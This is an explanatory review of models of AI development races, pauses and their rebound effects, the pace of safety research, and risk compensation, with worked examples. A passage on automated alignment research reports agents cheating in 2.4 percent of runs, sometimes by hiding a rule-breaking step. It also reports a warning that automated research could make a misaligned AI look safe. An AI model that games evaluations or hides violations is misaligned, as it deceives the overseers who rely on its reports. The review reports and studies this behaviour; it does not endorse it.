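If the pause never happens, the plan carries a launch risk of 50 percent, compared with 39 percent if the world had taken the full five years, also without a pause. Bostrom acknowledges that a developer can pause alone only until a competitor catches up, and that leads are currently a few months. Carlsmith also thinks restraint matters most as AI approaches transformative power, but he wants people to build the ability to slow down before they need it.

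### Whether safety knowledge grows with time or with capability

*Against racing to AGI* gives two reasons to think safety research depends on frontier AI. Researchers often can't tell whether findings about weaker systems apply to stronger ones, and capable AI can do some of the research itself. If so, slowing AI down also slows safety research. The paper still opposes racing, partly because racing leaves researchers less time with the systems at each level of capability.

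Both arguments can be right, because faster development can leave researchers knowing more about safety on a given date but less when AI reaches a given level of capability. Bostrom's model is about when to launch a single dangerous system, so it compares dates. If AI becomes dangerous in stages, safety depends on how much researchers know when AI reaches each stage.

One parameter can represent the disagreement. Let v be the speed at which capability rises, and let safety knowledge grow at

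speed at which S rises = σ(F) × v^η.

The function σ(F) describes how much more researchers learn from stronger AI, and η describes how much faster they learn when capability progress speeds up. If capability grows at speed v, the amount they learn at each capability level is proportional to v^(η−1). If η is 0, faster progress doesn't make them learn faster, so doubling the speed halves what they learn at each level, however steeply σ(F) rises. If η is 1, the amount they learn at each level doesn't depend on speed, so slowing down doesn't increase it.

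In Gan's scenario, doubling the speed of development at every level would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 87 percent if η is 0, and lower it to 65 percent if η is 1. The probability falls in the second case because the world spends half as long exposed to state risk. The two effects cancel when η is about two thirds, assuming that step risk doesn't depend on speed.

Nobody has measured η. Amodei's claim that researchers learn more from today's models concerns σ(F), so it doesn't show that faster development would leave them better prepared. Human judgment, outside review and conceptual research all take time, which suggests a low η. η would be closer to 1 if AI did most of the safety research and sped it up as much as it sped up capability research. Even then, safety would not catch up unless it received a larger share of the work or gained more from automation.

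### What AI can already do in safety research

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that automation is especially important if AI is about to advance very quickly, because human safety researchers are slow and scarce. Experiments from 2026 show rapid gains on problems where a test can score the answer.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each with about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and built on one another's results. A separate program scored the trained models and rejected methods that damaged their general abilities.

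The best methods closed part of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. On average, the agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the humans closed 20 percent of the gap and the agents 85 percent. Unlike the agents, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so the experiment doesn't show that agents have better ideas. It does show that trying many ideas has become cheap, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and the researchers earned $150 an hour.

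An earlier experiment gave agents a more open problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported that the agents outperformed human researchers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents recovered 97 percent of the performance that weak supervision would otherwise lose, in 800 hours of combined work costing about $18,000. This problem also had a score that the agents could improve by trial and error.

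σ(F) has probably risen steeply for this kind of research, and η may be fairly high because more computing power and better models directly produce more results. But Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because benchmarks for them already existed. They also caught agents cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, sometimes by hiding a step that broke the rules.

Other safety problems, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, are much harder to score. Chen and colleagues cite an argument that automated research can be dangerous on such problems, because people have to judge the results and may miss errors. Their results therefore don't provide an estimate of σ(F) for these problems.

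Even measured progress can be misleading. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs at Arcadia Impact that each produced a couple of hundred batches of dense, jargon-filled output. Researchers who read them often formed wrong impressions, and the scores that agents tried to raise often didn't measure what the task was meant to achieve. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated research could convince people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. In a model, such an error would raise estimated safety knowledge without lowering the hazard.

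If safety requires both research with a measurable goal and research that depends on human judgment, the slower kind limits overall progress. Suppose each kind makes up half of the work. Making the measurable half ten times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of only 1.8, and even completing that half instantly would only double the overall speed. A modeller should therefore give the two kinds separate productivity curves, with the curve for judgment-based research rising mainly with time.

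### How much delay remains after a pause

Extra time for human judgment is one of the main benefits of a pause, but a rebound can offset some of that gain. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power. Computing power quadruples during a 12-month pause at the start, so research resumes at twice its original speed.

The amount of research needed to finish development doesn't change. At full speed, it equals

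(12 / ln 2) × (2^(18/12) − 1) = 31.7 months at the initial speed.

After the pause, the remaining time T must satisfy

2 × (12 / ln 2) × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 31.7,

which gives T = 11.2 months. Development ends after 23.2 months instead of 18, so a 12-month pause delays the end by only 5.2 months. The next table varies this derived example.

| What happens | Development after the pause | Delay to the end |
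|---|---|---|
| Computing power grows as usual | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| It only doubles during the pause, then grows as usual | 14.4 months | 8.4 months |
| It stops growing during the pause, then grows as usual | 18 months | 12 months |
| It grows during the pause, then stops for good | 15.8 months | 9.8 months |
| Capability research gets 25% of computing power after the pause, instead of 50% | 14.4 months | 8.4 months |
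| Capability research gets 12.5% after the pause | 18 months | 12 months |
| Better algorithms double the research each chip can do during the pause | 8.6 months | 2.6 months |
| Better algorithms quadruple it | 6.5 months | 0.5 months |

A lasting limit on capability research can preserve the whole delay without restricting the supply of chips. Algorithmic work can undo almost all of the delay. The last two rows may exaggerate this effect, because the laboratory would have discovered some of the same algorithms during normal development. The rebound cancels less of the delay from a late pause, because less development remains to speed up. A 12-month pause at month 12 delays the end by 9.3 months.

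Long pauses lose the most time to the rebound. If computing power doubled every six months during a five-year pause, it would grow about a thousandfold, and the 18-month path would then take one month. The AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China includes a five-year pause, but that pause would begin at a later stage of development than this example covers.

### Whether an overhang would make a pause backfire

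The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could cause very fast progress when the agreement ends. Bostrom adds that people would have had no chance to learn from AI of intermediate strength. In an extreme case, a pause could last until dangerous models could run on ordinary consumer hardware, and nobody could then control them.

It is uncertain how much computing power and algorithmic progress would build up during a pause. Companies buy chips partly because they expect to train and sell stronger models, so a long pause might reduce investment. Developers may also struggle to improve algorithms for large models without training any. But demand for existing models could keep data centres growing, and a laboratory can move chips from serving customers to research as soon as a pause ends. Gan assumes that computing power grows at the same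 rate whatever the rules are, so the model can't settle this question.

A fast rebound is also not always more dangerous. With less time at each level, the world is less exposed to state risk, but researchers have less time to learn and step risk may increase. The next table shows the results for a 12-month pause at the start, with computing power growing as usual. In the second column, the step risk of each level is the same at any speed. In the third, it is proportional to speed, which corresponds to ζ = 2 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

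| Safety research | Probability of catastrophe if step risk doesn't depend on speed | If step risk is proportional to speed |
|---|---|---|
| Achieves nothing | 70% | 78% |
| Continues at its usual share of computing power | 52% | 59% |
| Also gets capability research's share during the pause | 20% | 24% |

Without a pause, the probability is 75 percent. If computing power did not grow during the pause and safety research kept its usual share, the probability would be 40 percent. The rebound therefore removes about a third of the benefit in the middle row. The pause raises the probability only if safety research achieves nothing and faster steps are more dangerous. These figures use Gan's assumption of constant productivity, but an early pause would help less if researchers learned little from weaker AI.

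The same growth in computing power can weaken an agreement before it expires. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a country six months behind a leader that has stopped developing AI. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret development to catch up. After two years it would need 5.7 months, which leaves the leader less time to detect the breach and respond. Limiting the growth of computing power would slow both the decline in catch-up time and the rebound, but each country would have to trust that the other was observing the limit.

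## Rival developers: when competition makes racing or restraint the outcome

Whether developers keep to a pause depends on what each would gain by breaking it. Most of the models discussed so far can't show this, because in them a single laboratory, regulator or planner makes the decision.

### Cutting safety to finish first

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In it, n teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

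Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the teams' enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added a risk of ε for nothing. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

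(s × e) / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

More teams and more enmity therefore make the winner less safe. A higher μ makes the winner safer, because ability then matters more than skimping on safety. The table shows the results of Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for μ = 2.

| Probability of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
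|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak has to cut corners to have any chance. If all capabilities are public, the best team, with a lead of Δ, chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, because at any higher level the runner-up would do better by undercutting it on safety. Close races are then very dangerous, since a small lead means a low safety level.

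In this model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but private information can be riskier than public information. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity 0.5, the risk is 42 percent if all capabilities are public and 56 percent if each team knows only its own. Adding teams can reduce the risk when capabilities are private and μ is high. At μ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

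Each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can watch a rival and respond. Leaving out such responses matters a great deal for the result about information.

### Racing for a prize with negative expected value

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, the firms put more into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

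There is also a critical number of firms above which each firm expects to lose, rather than benefit, from the arrival of AGI, yet they all keep racing. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

As a simplified example, suppose the prize is worth 1 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 1, and the probability of catastrophe is 20 percent. Each firm expects 0.8/2 − 0.2 = 0.2 if two equal firms compete, but only 0.8/8 − 0.2 = −0.1 if eight do. A firm would still stay in, because it would expect −0.2 if it dropped out while the others continued. The outcome is worse in the actual model because the risk also rises with the number of firms.

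Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer below the same critical number and more dangerous above it.

The likely reason is that firms care about when AGI arrives as well as who builds it. If they expect to benefit from AGI, they value speed partly because it brings the benefit sooner. When firms are richer, AGI will arrive soon anyway, so speeding up saves less time and they can afford to put more into safety. If firms expect to lose from AGI, they hold back to postpone the loss. When everyone is richer and AGI is coming soon regardless, holding back gains them little delay, so they shift towards speed.

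Limits on computing power could therefore lower risk in a crowded industry and raise it in a concentrated one. The model also supports the case for cautious public projects and binding commitments. If one firm convincingly commits to slowing down, its competitors slow down too. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, this may explain why some AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions in development, since common rules would ease the pressure on all of them.

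### When restraint can be an equilibrium

In Fudenberg and Koh's game, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. The safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' full speed. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, both firms face the same hazard, and a catastrophe permanently ends their profits.

Measure capability in months of full-speed development. Each month's worth of a firm's own capability raises its profits by a proportion α, and each month's worth of its rival's capability lowers them by a smaller proportion β. If both firms race, profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace themselves, staying exactly at the safety threshold, profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no hazard. With a discount rate of r, the values of the two paths, in months of current profit, are

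value of pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β)),

value of racing = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Here λ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise as the race goes on. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger, which means

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that both firms give up by pacing. If the hazard is lower than that, each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does, so permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium.

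Ruling out racing requires a higher hazard. A leader whose rival will always race can slow to the speed of the safety threshold. It then loses (1 − g)α in profit growth but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up, so slowing is worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − g)α. A firm that is level with its rival can't avoid the hazard by slowing, because the rival's capability would then become the frontier.

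Fudenberg and Koh's example uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. Reading the rates as percentages per month gives the following regions.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5% a month | Race, but not pace together forever |
| 0.5% to 1% a month | Either race or pace |
| Above 1% a month | Pace, but not follow a strategy of always racing |

Self-interest alone is a weak safeguard in this example, since firms may keep racing at an annual risk of about 10 percent. The firms count only their own lost profits, and restraint would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

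In the example, the effective hazard is 0.9 percent a month. Pacing is worth 40 months of current profit and racing 34.5, so both firms prefer to pace. Suppose one firm is at the safety threshold and 10 months ahead. If it slows to the threshold's speed, its rival catches up after 20 months. If both firms then pace, slowing down is worth 37.0 months of profit to the leader. If the rival keeps racing and the leader has to resume racing, slowing down is worth 34.0, less than the 34.5 from racing all along. The leader therefore has reason to slow down only if it expects its rival to slow down as well.

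Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up. A firm that is ahead may race a little further, but then waits for safety or its rival to catch up, unless racing forever gives it a higher payoff. Firms that are level pause if safety is close enough behind and otherwise race. If the hazard were 0.9 percent a month at any distance above the threshold, level firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about 12 months. Even firms willing to pace may therefore race forever if they start too far ahead of safety.

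### Faster safety progress and hidden capabilities

Faster safety progress has two opposite effects on these incentives. It makes racing less dangerous, which weakens the case for restraint, but it also lets firms grow faster while staying safe, so they give up less by holding back. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong as the first, so faster safety progress favours pacing.

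Faster safety progress may still never rule out racing. When safety advances almost as fast as capability, racing firms move past the threshold very slowly. If the hazard starts at zero and rises with distance past the threshold, it stays low for a long time, so racing becomes less dangerous as well as less beneficial. In the example, each month of distance adds about 0.064 percentage points to the monthly hazard, and racing stops being an equilibrium once safety advances at about two thirds of full speed. If the hazard rose half as steeply, racing would remain an equilibrium at any safety speed below full speed.

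This result changes if the hazard jumps at the threshold. Crossing the threshold then brings a substantial hazard at once, however slowly the firms advance past it, and fast enough safety progress does rule out racing.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, some months after developing it. During that lag it can race without its rival knowing, and it keeps the lead it has built even if the rival then starts to race. With the example's other values and a constant hazard above the threshold, the longest lag that still allows pacing depends on the hazard:

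| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which firms can pace |
|---|---|
| 0.55% a month | 4 months |
| 0.6% a month | 9 months |
| 0.9% a month | 61 months |
| 1% a month or more | Any lag |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is barely high enough to make restraint worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, report on their internal progress.

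This seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous, but developers use information differently in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team learns how close the race is before making a single, final choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can detect a rival's acceleration and respond to it, which makes accelerating less attractive. Openness is therefore more likely to help if developers can respond to each other over time.

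### Whether a worse catastrophe deters anyone

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back when the danger is high enough. Tan reaches the opposite conclusion for a race in which developers choose when to deploy AGI. If a catastrophe would harm both developers equally, each developer expects the same harm whichever option it chooses, so the harm doesn't affect its decision.

In a simplified version, a deployment fails with probability p and costs each developer D if it does. The winner of a successful race gets V, the loser gets L, and deploying costs I. Then

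deploying first = (1 − p)V − pD − I,

letting the rival deploy first = (1 − p)L − pD.

The difference is (1 − p)(V − L) − I, which doesn't depend on D. If p is 0.2, V is 1, L is 0, I is 0.1 and D is 10, deploying first is worth −1.3 and waiting is worth −2. Both are losses, but deploying is better by 0.7, and it would be better by the same amount if D were 100. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which developers deploy despite an expected loss. The region grows as D rises, because the expected loss grows while the incentive to deploy first doesn't change.

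The danger cancels out only if the rival will deploy when the developer waits and the rival's AI is just as dangerous. If waiting meant that the rival deployed with a 15 percent chance of failure instead of 20 percent, a developer facing a D of 100 would expect −15 from waiting and −19.3 from deploying, so it would wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, the danger doesn't cancel out because a leader that slows down lowers the hazard for both firms until its rival catches up. Tan's result therefore fits a race between equals better near its end than in its early years.

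Tan proposes two remedies, prize-sharing and private liability. Sharing the prize reduces V − L, and therefore the incentive to go first. In the example, splitting the prize equally makes waiting better by 0.1. Private liability would make the developer who deploys pay for the harm. Tan finds that it eliminates the suicide region when it reaches 2D, the combined loss to both players. Tan acknowledges that nobody could collect after an extinction, but argues that liability would still deter unsafe deployment because the same flaws could also cause smaller disasters.

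Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They allow the cost of a catastrophe to exceed the value of a safe victory. They find four possible situations:

- Both states pause, whatever the other does, because they consider a catastrophe so costly.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
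- Both would pause if they trusted each other to do the same, but would otherwise race.
- The leading state pauses, while the weaker one races to overtake it.

A simplified calculation shows how trust becomes the obstacle to restraint. Let a safe victory be worth 1, a safe defeat 0, and a catastrophe −C. If two equal states both pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, suppose the racer wins for certain but runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Each state then prefers to keep pausing if a catastrophe is only about 2.3 times as bad as a victory is good, or worse. But if the other state is already racing, pausing doesn't remove the 15 percent risk. C cancels out, as in Tan's model, and racing still gives a better chance of winning. Mutual racing is therefore an equilibrium even when mutual pausing is one too.

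Making defeat less bad lowers the threshold that C must exceed. If a safe defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 1.3. Roussel and colleagues also find that uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing attractive under more conditions.

Some researchers argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled superintelligence as harmful. They cite expert statements and opinion polls, which are indirect evidence of how governments weigh the risk. A government that feared catastrophe enough to prefer a mutual pause would still need to know that its rival had paused.

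### What drives laboratories to race

Different reasons for racing call for different policies. Gan separates these reasons in a model of three laboratories that follow the same 18-month scenario as the single-laboratory model. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research and keeps that share throughout.

A laboratory will accept another month of delay only if the delay removes enough hazard. Gan calls the required reduction in cumulative hazard its hurdle:

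hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize for commercial leadership as a fraction of the total value at stake, and κ measures how much arriving earlier improves the odds of winning that prize. With three laboratories, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. Of this, 0.25 points come from impatience, 0.5 from the hazard externality (each laboratory ignores the part of the danger that falls on its rivals), and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

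If a common rule bound all three laboratories and maximised their joint payoff, its hurdle would be only 0.25 percent. The table shows the results when Gan removes the other two forces.

| Forces that remain besides impatience | Share for capability research | Length of development | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
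| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39 percent if the externality is removed before it, because the two forces strengthen each other. The average of the two figures is 65 percent. It falls to 44 percent if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

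Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research, and then chose κ to produce that result. The share attributed to the contest is therefore whatever impatience and the externality leave unexplained. The percentages show how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a fast race, and aren't measurements of the industry.

The speed of the race also depends on the number of laboratories. With two laboratories, 11 percent of their computing power goes into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four, the share rises to 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the risk rises to 81 percent. These figures assume that adding laboratories does not change the total hazard at a given share of capability research.

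One laboratory's restraint achieves little. If it cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. This is less encouraging than Fudenberg and Koh's result, largely because Gan's laboratories set their shares once and can't make their restraint depend on what others do. Gan also expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, to have little effect on speed. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

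Gan finds that immediate publication of all capability research would slow the laboratories to the same pace as the common rule. Nobody could get ahead, and each laboratory's research would advance everyone's AI, so each would take the whole danger into account. In practice, publication takes time, and foreign rivals could also use the results. The common rule has a similar weakness, since its 69-month development period depends on no outsider catching up. If the rule could delay AI by only 12 months, the risk would be 47 percent.

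### How people play a race game

All these models assume that developers calculate their best response. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online to test how people behave in a simple race, and analysed the choices of 338 of them.

In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the fraction of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10,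 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Even at the highest risk level, where the chance of a setback could reach 90 percent, players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round game at that level, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe expect only about 7 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize with a 10 percent chance of a setback, and expects about 99 points.

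From the second round on, participants played Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, played Unsafe significantly more often than the others. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they were not. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices.

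The best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous move. In a regression that controlled for race position, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had played Unsafe. This fits models in which developers respond to each other, and it suggests that restraint can spread just as recklessness can. However, the researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and a correlation between successive choices doesn't show that one caused the other.

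The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

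The experiment also left out the shared catastrophe central to most of the models. A setback harmed only the winner, so the results can't show whether people take fewer risks when those risks endanger others. Participants played for a few pounds, without the boards, investors and regulators that influence a company's decisions.

### How language models play the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player game.

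| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People and the models differed more in their patterns of play than in their averages. Pham and colleagues grouped similar games and found eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among people, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but about half of its games fitted none of the patterns.

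The best predictor of the next move also varied by player. For people and Claude Sonnet 5, it was the opponent's last move; for GPT-5-nano, it was the gap between the players; and for two of the Gemini models, it was the maximum risk. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When the researchers told it to act as a risk-loving executive, it played Unsafe 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading.

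Some of this behaviour may not be strategic. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the game only 22 percent of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers presented the same rules with a different story. Larger models may follow the game much better. Still, anyone who simulates an AI race with language models in place of people should check that the result holds when the model or the wording changes.

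## Whether cheaper safety lowers risk when developers compete

The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, is an interactive version of a 2022 model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. It opens with a hypothetical case in which researchers discover how to make most AI systems safe with little loss of performance. Every developer adopts the method, but a few years later the AI systems in use are as dangerous as before. The model's explanation is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer.

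### The tradeoff between safety and performance

Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, describes a safety-performance frontier, a curve showing the highest performance a developer can achieve at each level of safety. Performance means how capable, and therefore how valuable, the AI is if no disaster happens. A developer on the frontier can increase performance only by accepting more risk, much as an investor has to accept more risk for a higher expected return.

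A safety breakthrough moves the frontier outwards, so an AI with the same performance becomes safer. But some systems that were too dangerous to build are now worth the risk, so developers move along the new frontier towards higher performance, especially if this helps them beat a rival. Total risk depends on which effect is larger.

Real developers may not be on the frontier. According to Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, lost usefulness is an important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but other factors may together matter more. Developers might then ignore a method that sacrifices little usefulness, and the breakthrough would have neither effect.

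### A contest that cancels the gain

A small example shows how compensation can cancel part or all of a breakthrough. Two developers each choose a level of performance, p₁ and p₂. They choose once, so they can't respond to each other as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's game do. The first developer wins with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Losing is worth nothing, and so is a disaster. The chance of avoiding a disaster is

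e^(−(p₁ + p₂) / A),

where A measures how much performance current safety methods can support.

One more unit of performance raises the first developer's chance of winning by a proportion 1/p₁ − 1/(p₁ + p₂), and lowers the chance of avoiding a disaster by a proportion 1/A. In equilibrium the two are equal. Since both developers choose the same p,

1/(2p) = 1/A, so p = A/2.

If A is 10, each developer chooses a performance of 5, and the risk of disaster is 1 − e^(−1), or 63 percent. If a breakthrough doubles A to 20 and performance stays at 5, the risk falls to 39 percent. But each developer now chooses 10, so the risk stays at 63 percent. The increase in performance cancels the whole safety gain because winning depends only on the ratio of the two performances. With A doubled, both developers can double their performance and have the same chance of winning and the same risk of disaster as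 before.

If performance is expensive, developers offset only part of the safety gain by raising performance. Suppose each unit of performance costs a developer 1 percent of the value of the prize. Each developer then chooses 3.6 units before the breakthrough and 5.8 after it. The risk falls from 51 to 44 percent. It would have fallen to 30 percent if performance had stayed at 3.6, so the increase in performance cancels about two thirds of the possible reduction.

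### A ceiling on performance

Developers may also reach a level of performance that they can't exceed at any reasonable cost. In the table, performance is again free but can't exceed 8.

| Safety methods (A) | Performance without a ceiling | Risk | Performance with a ceiling of 8 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 63% | 5 | 63% |
| 16 | 8 | 63% | 8 | 63% |
| 20 | 10 | 63% | 8 | 55% |
| 40 | 20 | 63% | 8 | 33% |
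| 80 | 40 | 63% | 8 | 18% |

Early safety improvements don't lower the risk, because the developers use them to raise performance. Once both developers reach the performance ceiling, every further improvement lowers the risk. However, Modeling Cooperation notes that if an improvement also helps researchers raise the ceiling, developers will still use some of it to raise performance, though probably less than when they are far below the ceiling.

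Safety research may therefore help most when developers care little about safety, since they are probably already pushing capability as far as they can. Cautious developers could respond to safety improvements by pushing capability further, so only very large improvements are certain to make them safer.

### When cheaper safety raises total risk

In some versions of the model, a breakthrough puts the world in more danger. Modeling Cooperation says this happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. The group considers both assumptions restrictive and the result highly unlikely in practice.

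This can happen if each developer in the example starts with 4 units of risk-free performance, perhaps from existing products, that count towards winning. With A at 10, each adds 1 risky unit, and the risk is 18 percent. With A at 20, each adds 6, and the risk is 45 percent. Before the breakthrough, the developers held back because they could compete fairly well without taking risks. The breakthrough removed most of their reason to hold back.

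The essay *notes on risk compensation* finds the same effect with one developer and no rival. The developer chooses a capability C, survives with probability e^(−C/S), where S is safety work, and values survival at C + k. Here k is how much better life without the AI is than a catastrophe. The best choice is

C = S − k, or zero if S is below k.

If k is 1, the developer deploys nothing until S reaches 1. The risk is 39 percent when S is 2 and 53 percent when S is 4. If C can't exceed 3, further increases in S lower the risk, to 22 percent when S is 12. The essay compares this with aviation. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer.

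The essay therefore takes the danger more seriously than Modeling Cooperation does. It argues that compensation should typically be more than complete if developers prefer life without the AI to a catastrophe and safety concerns keep them far below the performance they would otherwise choose. It still expects compensation to be partial in most cases, because safety concerns often don't hold developers back that far and people take time to respond. The two sources agree that the effect of a safety improvement depends heavily on whether it helps the most capable systems as well as the modest ones. A method that works only on moderately capable AI gives developers less reason to build something stronger.

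### Cheaper computing power and subsidies

Governments or cloud providers could also try to make safety cheaper by lowering the price of computing power, which developers use for both safety and performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a contest in which a developer spends Xₚ on performance and Xₛ on safety:

performance p = B × Xₚ^β,

odds of not causing a disaster = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ).

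The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance, respectively, respond to computing power, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Multiplying spending on both safety and performance by c multiplies the odds of a safe outcome by c^(α − θβ). Cheaper computing power therefore makes a race between identical developers safer if θ is below α/β and more dangerous if θ is above it.

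For example, let α and β both be 0.5, so the limit for θ is 1. Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and cheaper computing power lets it quadruple the amount it uses for both safety and performance. Its performance doubles. If θ is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to about 7 percent. If θ is 1.5, it rises to about 14 percent. A rising safety budget therefore doesn't show that AI is becoming safer. The paper gives no estimate of θ for real systems.

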